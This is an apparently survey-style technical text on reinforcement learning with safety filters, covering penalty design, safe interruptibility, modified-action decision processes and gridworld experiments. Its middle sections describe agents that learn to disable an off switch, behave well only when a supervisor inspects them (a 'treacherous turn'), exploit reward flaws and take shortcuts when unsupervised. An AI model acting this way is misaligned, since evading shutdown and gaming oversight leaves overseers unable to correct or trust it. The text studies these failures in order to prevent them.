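A fixed penalty per override would lower the reward for every unsafe proposal by the same amount, so the region above 0.4 would still be as flat as before, with a step at its edge. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, including one on a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed penalties or none.

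The learning tuple must also pair the penalty with the proposed action, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* states explicitly. If the algorithm recorded the executed action, the tuple for a proposal of 0.9 would be (s, 0.4, s′, −0.29), and the critic would attribute the penalty to the safe command 0.4. This may explain why a distance penalty helped little when Lin and colleagues added it to a method whose critic learned from executed actions. The penalty made no difference to the return on the bike-sharing task, and it helped under only some random seeds on a second task, dividing traffic among the routes of a communication network.

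### What the weight changes

In principle the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, because the agent could propose the filtered actions itself and avoid the penalty. But this requires the policy to hit the boundary exactly. A policy that explores, or a slightly inaccurate network, will sometimes overshoot, and the penalty's weight determines how far from the boundary it should stay.

The cart shows the trade-off. Suppose that in case B the policy draws its proposals from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 and can adjust only the mean. The mean that maximizes the new reward depends on w:

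| Weight w | Best mean proposal | Share of proposals overridden | Average executed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 95% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 76% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 37% | 0.34 |

The agent still relies on the filter almost all the time when the weight is small, but when the weight is large it stays further from the edge and earns less task reward, because a faster command is better in case B.

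Over many steps, the critic learns the task return minus the expected sum of future penalties:

Q_new(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − Q_pen(s, a)

Even a safe command can therefore lose value if it leads to a state where the filter will have to intervene. Increasing w gives Q_pen more weight, and if w is too large, the agent can end up avoiding corrections at the expense of the task.

### Remedies for a filter inside the policy

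Adding a penalty to the reward can't fix the second form of the problem, because the filter's zero slope cancels the critic's gradient whatever the reward contains.

The common solution is to add a term to the policy's training objective. Training then adjusts the policy both to raise the critic's value and to reduce w · ‖a − F(s, a)‖² for its current proposal. The algorithm can calculate this term's slope directly, so a proposal of 0.9 moves down even though the critic's signal is blocked. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term of this kind to SAC and trains the critic on the executed actions.

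The extra term depends only on the current action and vanishes at the boundary, so in case A it lowers the proposal to about 0.4 and no further. The task's signal reaches the policy only once the proposal is inside the safe range, and moving it there might require an update made for some other state.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns only the penalties. It takes the proposed action as input, and its training target is

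w · ‖a − F(s, a)‖² + γ · Q_pen(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next proposal. For the cart at 0.9, with w = 1, γ = 0.9 and an estimate of 0.1 for the next state, the target is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The policy then follows the difference between two signals:

∇J = E[ ∇π · ∇F · ∇Q_pol ] − E[ ∇π · ∇Q_pen ]

The second signal doesn't pass through the filter, so ∇F can't block it. Because Q_pen also includes future corrections, its slope can continue into the safe range and move the policy away from the boundary. In Markgraf and colleagues' single-state demonstration, the extra term moved the policy only as far as the boundary, while the penalty critic moved it into the interior of the safe range.

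### Markgraf and colleagues' experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies on the four tasks from the previous section. The pendulum and the quadrotor have to stay near an equilibrium in the middle of the safe region, as in case A. The navigation task is closer to case B, because at least one of three obstacles always lies between a small robot and its goal, and the shortest safe path passes close to it. In the building task, the policy controls a battery and a heat pump. It has to keep the temperature near a set point and the electricity bill low, and these goals sometimes agree and sometimes conflict with the safety limits.

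They used TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones, with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They evaluated each version's seven trained policies on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' other settings without a filter and then kept them fixed. The table compares TD3's average returns with each remedy, at its best weight, to the earlier results without a remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

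| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies for the filter-as-policy version improved its return on all four tasks and reduced the convergence failures described earlier. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the building task, and the extra term did better on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this difference to where the best action lies. On navigation it is usually on the boundary, so a remedy that stops there can still reach it.

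The reward penalty was less reliable. It helped on the quadrotor, where the highest weight cut the average number of overrides per episode from 194 to 46, and helped slightly on navigation. On the pendulum and the building, it lowered the return at every weight tested. The trained pendulum policy hardly ever triggered the filter even without a penalty, so the penalty could improve little. With a weight of 2, the policy's return fell to −45.5.

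Some of the four weights worked badly, in a different way on each task. On the quadrotor, a weight of 0.1 still left 170 overrides per episode and didn't improve the return. In the building, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated overrides, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9, respectively. On navigation, a weight of 2 lowered the return to −48.1 and increased overrides from 84 to 97 per episode, though a penalty should reduce them.

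In statistical tests on every task, at least one improved filter-as-policy version matched or beat the filter-as-environment version with a penalty. This comparison somewhat favours the filter-as-policy approach, because its two remedies gave it eight chances per task to find a good setting, while the filter-as-environment version had four. Returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on navigation. The remedies did little to shorten the filter-as-policy version's long training times.

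A reward penalty and a penalty critic share a column because they should lead to the same policy for A2C, for the reason given in the previous section. The extra term acts on the mean of the policy's bell curve.

| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −58.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −24.8 |
| Building energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | – |

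(For the extra term on the building task, Markgraf and colleagues print the same figures for A2C as for TD3, which looks like a copying error.)

Aliasing can do a lot of harm to a stochastic policy, as the pendulum results show. Without a remedy, the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced this to 0.5 times, but with a weight of 2 the return was −156.4, hardly better than with no penalty. With the extra term, the return was between about −7 and −8 at every weight. On the navigation task, every remedy lowered A2C's return, and unmodified A2C also earned a higher return than every version of TD3.

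Markgraf and colleagues recommend the unmodified filter-as-environment version as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They recommend the improved filter-as-policy versions where better returns justify the extra computation. Their results support the first recommendation well. For TD3, the penalty people normally add to the filter-as-environment version clearly helped on only one task in four.

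### Learning without the projection's slope

Another approach keeps the projection but never differentiates it. Lin and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, a technique for optimizing within constraints. In case A, with a proposal of 0.9, the algorithm

1. projects the proposal to 0.4 and reads the critic's slope there, which is −0.4;
2. finds the safe command furthest in the direction of improvement, which is 0;
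3. moves a small fraction of the way towards it, say 5 percent, to get a target of 0.38;
4. trains the policy to output something closer to 0.38.

The policy gets a useful target inside the safe range, no matter how far outside that range its proposed action was. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on total joint power, the average return over five seeds was 6,513 with this method, compared with 3,065 for projection with a reward penalty and 1,399 for a projection layer inside the policy.

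But the baselines in that comparison were weak, because their critics were trained on executed actions and then used to evaluate the policy's proposed ones. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 algorithms with ten seeds each, including a TD3 version of Lin and colleagues' method. On HalfCheetah with the same power limit, that method scored 6,213. Ordinary TD3 scored 6,062 when its critic learned from executed actions, 8,255 when it learned from proposed ones, and 8,475 with an added penalty for violations.

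Markgraf and colleagues found an advantage for the filter-as-environment version, but Kasaura and colleagues did not find the same advantage. In Kasaura and colleagues' additional runs with smaller training batches, a projection layer inside the policy scored higher than unmodified TD3 with proposed actions on HalfCheetah (7,053 against 5,826) but lower on a walking robot (2,837 against 3,409). Their action limits were simpler than the safe sets in Markgraf and colleagues' balancing tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

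A designer can also replace the projection with a mapping that has no flat region. Kasaura and colleagues' *radial squashing* shrinks every proposal towards the centre of the safe set. With a centre at 0.2, the cart's version would be

executed u = 0.2 + 0.2 · tanh((u − 0.2) / 0.2)

The mapping turns a proposal of 0.5 into 0.381 and one of 0.9 into 0.3996, so the two no longer look identical. But its slope at 0.9 is only about 0.004, so learning from there would still be slow. It also changes safe proposals (0.3 becomes 0.292). The mapping performed about as well as a projection layer with TD3 and ran much faster, but with SAC it did badly under two of the constraints on a robot arm. *FlowPG* (2024) replaces the projection with a normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network.

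Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem for algorithms that compute the reward's gradient directly through a differentiable simulator. That gradient must also pass through the filter to reach the policy. They changed either the filter's mapping from proposed to safe actions or the gradient used for that mapping during learning, while still executing only safe actions. On three control tasks, the resulting policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter and those trained with conventional algorithms.

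## Does the agent ignore interventions or plan around them?

Even when a filter makes unsafe actions look alike, the agent can learn where overrides happen and how much they reduce its reward. If an operator often stops a robot in a certain corridor, the robot collects less reward on routes through it. Its learning algorithm may then favour other routes, or a detour that disables the stop button. Alternatively, the algorithm may keep learning as though nobody had stopped the robot. The outcome depends largely on which action the algorithm assumes the agent will take next.

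### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to carry a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximizes its reward stays inside and sorts. The robot learns the wrong job because of the interventions, even though the designer chose the right rewards.

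Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them, and should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Their formal definition has three ingredients: a function I(s) that marks the states where an interruption should begin, a fallback policy π_INT that takes over, and a probability θ that the interruption takes effect. The agent's actions then follow

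executed policy = θ · I(s) · π_INT + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π

where π is the policy the agent is learning. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise towards 1 during training while π still approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions.

An agent can fail this test by being too good at maximizing reward. Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and always choosing b is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, always choosing a is worth at most

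1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² / (1 − 0.5) = 1.75

An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses b and never enters the second state.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step, both move the estimate for the action the agent has just executed towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q in the next state)

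Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the action the agent executes in the next state)

Suppose the agent takes action a in the first state, and an interruption then forces action b in the second. Q-learning still uses the value of a in its target, because a is the best action in the second state. The interruption only makes its estimate of b's value more accurate. Sarsa uses the value of b, so its estimate for entering the second state falls with every interruption until the agent avoids that state.

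Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its target, which then uses a next-state action sampled from π, the policy without interruptions, instead of the action the agent executes there.

Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in every computable, deterministic environment. The agent is uncomputable, so nobody could run it, but they offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that being able to learn and plan does not by itself make an agent resist interruption, though it provides no method for building such an agent. They leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as policy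 gradients, can also be safely interruptible.

### Overrides as part of the decision problem

In Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an interruption depends on the situation and not on what the agent was about to do. A safety filter also checks the proposed action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover both cases with the *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The MAMDP adds one function:

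P_A(a | π, s) = probability that the agent executes a in state s when its policy is π

For the cart, P_A takes all the probability that π gives to commands above 0.4 and moves it to 0.4. Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting distribution of executed actions the *empirical policy*.

P_A takes the whole policy as input, so an override can depend on what the policy would do in other states or on the activity inside its neural network. P_A can also represent unintended changes, such as those caused by a damaged motor or by compressing a network to fit on small hardware.

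In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy give the same result, so it makes little difference which one an algorithm uses. When a safety filter overrides actions, the definitions give different results. Langlois and Everitt compare four of these definitions.

*Reward maximization* selects the policy that earns the highest total reward with overrides in effect. Evolution strategies do this by testing variations of a policy, measuring the total reward of each, and moving towards the better ones. They don't use the structure of individual steps, so any effect an override has on the total reward can affect which policy they learn.

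*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires a table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ highest Q in the next state ]

and a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q. P_A appears nowhere in either condition. The solution is therefore the best policy for the same environment without overrides, however complicated the overrides are. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy.

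*Virtual policy value* replaces the highest Q with the Q of an action sampled from the virtual policy. It also omits P_A, so the resulting policy is again the one that would be best if there were no overrides. Langlois and Everitt's *Virtual Sarsa*, which uses this objective, updates its table the same way as Orseau and Armstrong's repaired Sarsa.

*Empirical policy value* samples the next action from P_A, as standard Sarsa does when it uses the executed action. The Q-table then correctly predicts the return from executing a now and facing overrides later. The policy picks the action with the highest Q, so it accounts for future overrides but ignores the chance that the current action will be overridden.

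This last objective sometimes has no solution. In one example, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses 3 every time. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 to a policy that sometimes chooses action 1, so the policy should always choose 3. Once it does, the supervisor intervenes, the value of 3 drops to −0.8, and action 1 becomes the better choice.

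### Two ways to avoid an override

An algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers policies that steer towards states where overrides restrict the agent less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it prefers policies that escape an override at the current step. Such a policy may choose an action that doesn't trigger the filter, or have an internal structure that looks harmless to an inspector.

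Langlois and Everitt derive these incentives from causal diagrams. The override rule P_A can affect the reward through the policy, which training adapts to the overrides, and through the executed action, which the overrides change. If these two routes meet before the policy has influenced any state, the agent can gain by changing its policy to escape the current override. If they meet at a later state, the agent can gain by steering towards a different state. The diagram for Q-learning contains no modified action, so neither incentive arises.

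| Objective | Algorithm tested | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Avoiding an override is not always adversarial. A cart policy that proposes 0.4 because the filter would override 0.9 is doing what the correction penalties in the previous section are meant to teach. The incentive to avoid overrides becomes dangerous when avoiding them is easier than behaving well.

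### An agent that passes inspection

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the four algorithms should behave differently. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 percent of the time the environment gives it the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort. In simulation, completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw gives 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting always gives -3.

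When the agent is in reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in 100 independent runs, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment:

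| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. Because of how the program broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with roughly this policy, then moved to policies that earned less. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assign a value of 3 to exploiting in reality and keep attempting it, although the supervisor aborts almost every episode. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality leads to an abort, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes.

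Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in simulation so that the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that cooperates until it can gain more by defecting. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though these earned the least reward, because the overseer can see from their failed attempts that something is wrong with the reward function.

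The experiment confirms the theory in an environment designed around it. It does not show how likely a learning algorithm is to find such a policy in a larger task. Even with three states, evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

### The off switch and the whisky

The other two environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for testing safety problems. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step.

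In the *off-switch* environment, the shortest route passes through a cell where the agent has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends. A button disables the interruptions, but the agent has to take a longer route to press it. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but Leike and colleagues want an agent that doesn't press it.

In the *whisky and gold* environment, a flask of whisky lies on the way to the gold. Drinking it earns the agent 5 points, but afterwards 90 percent of its actions are random. This delays the agent so much that it is better off walking around the flask.

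Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of the tasks. For the whisky task, for example, they used a smaller grid and biased the drunken agent's steps away from the goal so that drinking would still make the goal harder to reach. They report 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm in the main text, but 10 million steps and 10 runs in the appendix.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
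|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

(Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies in the off-switch environment, probably because of its fixed learning rate.)

No algorithm does what the designers want in both environments, because both replace the agent's chosen actions with others. The interruption makes the agent stand still, and the whisky makes most of its steps random. Q-learning computes the value of the next state as if the agent could then act freely, so it ignores the button, which only lengthens its route, and drinks the whisky, which adds 5 points on the way to the gold. Empirical Sarsa includes the replacement actions in its estimates, so it avoids the whisky but also presses the button.

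Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. This explanation is incomplete, because Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

### Recording the executed action

All of these results assume that the algorithm records the executed action. If it records the proposed one, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to plan around it. To get both tasks right, Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer record the executed action for interruptions and the proposed action for whisky. This works only when the override depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, who checks the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

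This conflicts with the earlier advice to record the proposed action, because recording it gives the agent a reason to avoid states where the filter intervenes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) deliberately allows this by using a *filtered* decision process, in which the filter is part of the environment.

Whether the agent should take overrides into account depends on what they are for. If a filter will always be present, the agent should treat it as part of its environment, like a wall. A delivery robot that ignored the filter could keep choosing a route where the filter always stops it, just as Q-learning kept choosing reality in Simulation-Oversight. The agent should not take an operator's stop button into account, because the operator wants to correct the robot without changing what it tries to achieve. Some cases fall in between. Orseau and Armstrong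 mention an agent that is shut down every night from 2 to 3 a.m. It should not resist the shutdown, but it should avoid being halfway through a delicate job when the shutdown begins.

### A strict filter prevents the necessary exploration

The proofs also assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The algorithm stores its estimates in a table with one entry per state-action pair, so it learns nothing about an action that it never executes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require interruptions to fail sometimes. In one of their schedules, after n visits to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and an interruption fails with probability c′/√n. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then cc′/n, and since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action.

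With c and c′ both equal to 1, interruptions would fail about 200 times during the first 10,000 visits to a dangerous state. In about 10 of these cases the agent would act at random, and in the rest it would take the action it currently preferred. This may be tolerable if a failure only wastes a robot's time, but not if the robot could fall off a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out permanent damage.

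A strict safety filter completely violates the condition. An algorithm that records executed actions gets no data on a command of 0.9 near the edge. In a table of values, the entry for 0.9 therefore keeps its starting value. If that is higher than the value of every command the cart can execute, the agent proposes 0.9 forever, and its proposals are no evidence of what would happen without the cap.

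Simulation-Oversight avoided this problem because agents could easily pass its supervisor's check by accident. Langlois and Everitt's table-based agents took random actions 10 percent of the time, including during the check, so a policy that preferred to exploit the flaw would pass about 7 percent of the time. That was often enough for the agent to learn that exploiting the flaw in reality earns a reward of 3.

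Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looks for rules that restrict an agent without blocking any action completely. On a 4 × 4 grid, a rule against moving right twice in a row still lets the agent move right from any cell if it arrives by a suitable route. If the agent may move right only after two moves up, however, it can never move right in the bottom two rows. Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such rules to preserve the best policy, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. The approach also offers little help with a cliff, where stepping off is fatal however the agent got there.

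### Deep networks

A neural network shares its parameters among all states and actions, so the proofs for tabular learning no longer apply. Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained each for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In the off-switch environment, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the tabular theory would suggest.

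Rainbow's result depended on two implementation choices. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that it recorded the executed action during an interruption. They also switched off *n-step returns*, a standard part of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before using the critic's estimate. With three-step returns, the sum includes rewards from drunken steps, and the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update also learned to avoid it. An ordinary deep Q-learning package may include neither change, so it may not ignore interruptions.

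An agent that ignores overrides can still behave differently when it is supervised. In Leike and colleagues' *absent supervisor* environment, a supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal, but only if the supervisor is present. It is supposed to take the long way every time. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. The supervisor here changes the reward rather than the action, so the property that made Rainbow ignore the off switch doesn't prevent this behavior.

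### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C and PPO don't exactly match any of the four objectives. If the filter's response depends only on the state and the proposed action, and the algorithm records the proposed action, the update targets the filtered system's return, as explained earlier. Overrides then affect learning at both the current step and later steps, as in reward maximization. A2C's use of the button is consistent with this.

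The similarity probably ends when the override depends on the policy's behaviour elsewhere. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor checks how the agent behaves in simulation before letting it act in reality, and behaving well in simulation leads to more reward only because of this check. An ordinary policy gradient would credit the action in simulation only with the 0 points it earned there, not with the 3 points it made possible in a later episode. So, like Empirical Sarsa, it would probably learn to exploit in both places and then prefer the simulation. Langlois and Everitt did not run a policy-gradient method on this environment.

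Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on an artificial task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment inverted the policy's preferences, so the agent executed an action less often the more probability the policy gave it. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. The three table-based algorithms always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost equally between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54, the lowest of all. They leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

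A more recent version of PPO leaves overridden steps out of the policy update. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to fly to a destination through moving traffic while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. The policy isn't updated on the actions it proposed during an override, because the drone didn't execute them, but the critic still learns from the rewards the drone collected. The outcome of an override can therefore affect how the algorithm evaluates earlier actions, but not how it evaluates the proposals made during the override. This approach is closest to the empirical policy value.

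Such a drone could in principle learn to avoid situations that trigger overrides, but the study doesn't test this, because training scheduled the overrides at random times that the drone could not influence. It examines what happens when the policy regains control. The policy's memory, which summarizes what the drone has observed, keeps updating while someone else is steering. Conrad and colleagues found that after an interruption the memory held less recoverable information about the task and the risk of collision rose. They also tested three new designs that tell the policy when a supervisor has replaced its action. The best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 percent compared with a standard recurrent policy that had the same training.

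A policy with sound values can still fly badly after an override if its memory is in a state that it rarely encountered in training. The proofs about ignoring interruptions do not cover this problem because they concern what the agent learns to value. Telling the policy about overrides helps, but it also gives the policy the information it would need to behave differently under supervision, as in the absent supervisor environment.

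### When avoiding interventions becomes the goal

Some methods train the agent to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose only reward is −1 whenever a supervisor triggers an emergency stop. This works well if the supervisor stops every action that an expert would not take, because the expert's policy is then the only one that avoids all stops. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, a huge number of useless policies also avoid all stops.

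In one example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which trains only on avoiding interventions, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues' method starts from an existing policy that encodes some knowledge of the task and penalizes departures from that policy. It produced a lander that completed the landing. The improvement depends on the starting policy, because the stops don't indicate where the lander should go.

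A correction penalty can create a weaker form of the same incentive. Even Q-learning, which ignores overrides that change only the action, responds to them when each one also lowers the recorded reward. The task reward counters this incentive, but if the penalty is large enough, the agent can earn more reward by avoiding the places where the filter intervenes than by doing the work there.

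## Does filtering speed up learning, and does it lower final performance?

A safety filter can speed up learning by preventing failures that would end an episode early. It can also slow learning by hiding the results of unsafe actions, and it can lower final performance by blocking the best behaviour. The net effect depends mostly on how strict the filter is and whether the policy trained with it.

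### Saved failures and missing data

Suppose the cart's untrained policy draws each command at random between 0 and 1, and the cart is near the edge at every step. Without a filter, 60 percent of commands send the cart over, so it survives five steps only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). When the filter caps commands at 0.4, no episode ends in a fall. However, 60 percent of proposals now become the same command, 0.4, so the agent learns less from each step than the variety of its proposals suggests.

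Longer episodes help most when rewards are rare, because an agent that crashes early never learns that reaching the goal is rewarded. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives this as a reason shields improve learning with sparse rewards, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also reports faster convergence with a shield in its experiments. Alshiekh and colleagues reported better learning in most of their tests, and most algorithms in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor benchmark did far better with a filter.

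The benefit is smaller when the agent can easily learn to avoid the danger by itself. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), shields improved learning in grid worlds where the route to the goal ran close to pits. They did not necessarily improve it in a grid world with a slippery shortcut, where safe routes seemed easier to learn. An unfiltered agent can also do well at its task without becoming safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded agents in a grid world with lava earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it violated the safety rule throughout training.

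Whether learning is faster also depends on whether it is measured in episodes, steps or real time. Filtered episodes last longer, so the same number of episodes contains more steps. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore compares agents by training steps, and every shielded agent still outperformed the unshielded one. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) usually needed about as many steps as unshielded training, and sometimes more. It also took much longer in real time, mainly because it had to construct the shield.

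### The cost of an over-cautious filter

In case A the best command is 0.2, so a cap of 0.4 still allows it. If the designer is unsure where the edge is and lowers the cap to 0.1, the best possible reward falls from 0 to −(0.1 − 0.2)² = −0.01, and more training cannot recover the difference.

| Cap | Best reward in case A | Best reward in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.16 |
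| 0.2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.36 |

In case A, the designer can halve the cap without losing reward, because the best command is still allowed. In case B, every reduction lowers the reward, because the best safe command is at the boundary. A safety margin therefore lowers reward much more when the task pushes the machine towards the limit than when it keeps the machine well inside the safe range.

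Experiments with learned policies show the same kind of loss. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents with a strict risk threshold of 0.01 did slightly worse than an agent with a threshold of 0.5. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* tests a learned filter on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal. When one regularization term was removed from its training, the filter was still good but more restrictive, and control performance fell.

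### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a filter does not lower final performance if it is permissive enough. To define "permissive enough", they start from a set of failure states, such as the cart lying below the edge. Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop in time. They therefore define Ω* as the largest set of states within which some policy can stay forever without failing. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*.

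A *perfect* filter φ meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

1. φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

For the cart, the cap at 0.4 is a perfect filter. The cap at 0.1 breaks the second condition because it changes a safe proposal of 0.2. A filter that stops the cart after any proposal above 0.4 is also perfect, since the definition allows any safe replacement for an unsafe action.

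The theorem consists of three claims about training with such a filter. First, the system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. Second, an algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

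The first claim follows from the first condition, provided that training starts inside Ω*. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary decision process. For the third, Oh and colleagues compare two equations for the best achievable value of a state. If the agent may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state after a)] }

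If it may propose anything and the filter corrects it, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(next state after φ(s, a))] }

The first condition keeps unsafe actions out, and the second lets the agent execute any safe action by proposing it, so across all proposals a, the outputs φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too. On the cart, searching all commands from 0 to 1 with the cap at 0.4 gives the same maximum as searching from 0 to 0.4 directly. With the cap at 0.1, the search covers only 0 to 0.1, which causes the loss in case A.

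Markgraf and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, compares two ways of modelling the same filter, so it leaves open whether a more permissive filter would allow a higher return. Oh and colleagues rule out that possibility by requiring the filter to allow every safe action.

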